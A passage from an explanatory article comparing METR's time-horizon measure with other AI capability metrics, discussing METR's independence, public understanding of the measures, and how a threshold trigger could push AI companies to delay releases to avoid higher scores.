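METR uses the same method to measure the time horizons of several companies' models. It publishes enough detail that Moss, as well as Nguyen and Fithian, could refit its curves. Outsiders cannot reanalyze OpenAI's perplexity figures or the redacted evidence on Anthropic in this way. The Epoch Capabilities Index and METR's expenditure horizon also come from outside the AI companies, although the expenditure horizon has almost no history yet.

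METR's independence has limits. The 30-person organisation gets most of its funding from private philanthropies, according to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*, but AI companies give it free computing credits. For its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the text. That arrangement matters less when METR measures the time horizon of a public model, because it needs no confidential information.

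People outside the field can also understand a horizon in hours more easily than points on an index, which helps if a government or a board has to act on it. But they often misunderstand it, as MIT Technology Review noted, according to Newsroom America's summary. People are less likely to mistake a log-perplexity of 0.76 for the time an AI can work alone, but it means little to anyone who doesn't train language models.

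The Indian Express reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have competed for the longest time horizons. A trigger would weaken their incentive to compete, because a company close to the limit would benefit from a lower score. The easiest way to get a lower score is to delay the model's release, which would keep the model off METR's public chart.
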